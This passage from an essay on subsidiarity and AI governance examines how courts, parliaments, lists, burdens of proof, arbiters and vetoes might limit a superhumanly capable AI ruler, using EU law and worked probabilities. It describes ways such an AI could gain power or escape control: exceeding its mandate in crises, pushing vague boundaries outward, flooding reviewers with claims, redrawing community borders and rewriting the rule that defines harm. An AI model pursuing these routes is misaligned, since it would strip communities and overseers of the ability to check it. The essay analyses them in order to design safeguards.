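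Having several checks may help less than it seems to. A central bank can be secretive and still answer to a committee of legislators, who can also replace its governor. Rost argues that with a far more capable ruler, such checks fail together, because each depends on people being able to judge what the ruler has done. Suppose a court, a parliament and an appointments board each miss one abuse in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one abuse in a thousand. But if they all rely on the same auditors to explain the AI's conduct, and the auditors miss one abuse in ten, all three will miss it too, and together they are no better than a single check.

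An AI's powers could also grow without any abuse. Rost describes three ways:

- Legislatures may hand over further subjects because the AI has done well with the first ones.
- In a crisis, the AI may exceed its mandate, do it well and win approval afterwards.
- Boundaries between subjects are vague, and an AI that sees how everything is connected has a reason to push them outward.

The first way is the hardest to object to, since people vote for every step. Suppose a village has twenty powers and each year has a 5 percent chance of giving up each power it still has. If it never takes one back, it will have about seven left after twenty years, even though nobody ever proposed abolishing its self-government.

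### Lists, burdens of proof, arbiters and vetoes

The designers could write a closed list of the AI's powers, as Forethought does with its nightwatchman. A list needs the least judgment to apply, but it leaves out whatever its drafters failed to foresee. A list written before gene editing existed wouldn't cover the village's modified microbe. Drafters who expect such gaps tend to add a general clause, whose scope can then grow. The Union's list of exclusive powers, reproduced in the European Committee of the Regions' *Guide on Subsidiarity* (2024), names a few subjects such as trade policy and the euro. It then adds any international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". As the Union adopts more common rules, more agreements will fall under that clause.

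Emergency clauses have the same weakness. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows exceptional measures in a crisis without the European Parliament's participation. In 2025 the Parliament objected to the Commission's use of it for an €800 billion rearmament plan, and said the article shouldn't become a way around other procedures. The Commission replied that many recent crises had required exceptional responses. Both may be right, and an AI that handled emergencies well would have an even better excuse for bypassing normal procedures.

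Instead of using a list, the designers could put the burden of proof on the AI whenever it wants a power. This lets the division of powers adapt to new harms, but the AI will win too often. Rost notes that a very capable AI could show that it does almost any task better than lower levels can. The lawmakers in the lorry case lost because they had no data, which an AI would always have. It could also keep bringing cases. If reviewers wrongly accept one bad case in fifty and the AI brings 200 a year, it gains four powers a year that it shouldn't have, or 80 in twenty years. If each power lapsed after five years unless the AI proved its case again, it would wrongly hold only about 20 at any time, but the reviewers would have to stay alert indefinitely.

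An independent arbiter could decide whether the AI had met its burden. The Union's experience suggests that judges will usually defer to the centre when a question looks political, and they would probably defer more to an AI whose reasoning they couldn't follow. Arbiters appointed by the communities might favour them and overlook real spillovers. A second AI could follow the first one's reasoning, but if the two had similar training they might make the same mistakes. The communities would then depend on the second AI's goodwill as well, since its rulings would determine the size of their domains.

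A veto would give communities the most protection, but the typical mistake under it is to block something nearly everyone needs, such as a rule against polluting a river. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli find vetoes in the versions of subsidiarity that guard most against interference, including Althusius's. Economic federalism rules out vetoes because the centre sometimes has to overrule a community that free-rides on the others. Unanimity is fragile even among well-meaning communities. If each of 100 communities independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing a good rule, the rule will pass only 37 percent of the time. If a third of them must refuse to block it, as with a yellow card, the rule will almost always pass.

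Someone also has to decide which groups get a veto. Under apartheid, South Africa's government forced black people into separate "homelands" it had created, and defenders of the policy appealed to a tradition of self-government close to Althusius's. An AI that could redraw community borders could likewise turn a majority that opposed it into a minority in most communities. Each community's veto would therefore have to cover changes to its own borders.

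The four remedies fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use each where its failures do the least harm. If a village wrongly vetoes better street lighting, the village bears most of the loss. A veto suits such matters, and worship too, as long as it doesn't breach the floor of rights. A veto would be reckless for a pathogen that could kill millions, where a short list of central powers is safer even if it leaves something out. For rivers and smoke, the AI could carry the burden of proof before an arbiter, because people can usually measure the damage and reverse a bad ruling.

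Sorting decisions into these groups requires a rule about what counts as harm. An AI that could rewrite that rule could escape all its other limits by reclassifying the lamps as a danger to the public. The communities should therefore be able to veto changes to the rule, perhaps by a one-third vote. New kinds of harm would sometimes go uncounted while the communities argued. The AI could be allowed to act on those harms for a few months at a time, provided that its authority then expired and the AI could not renew it alone.
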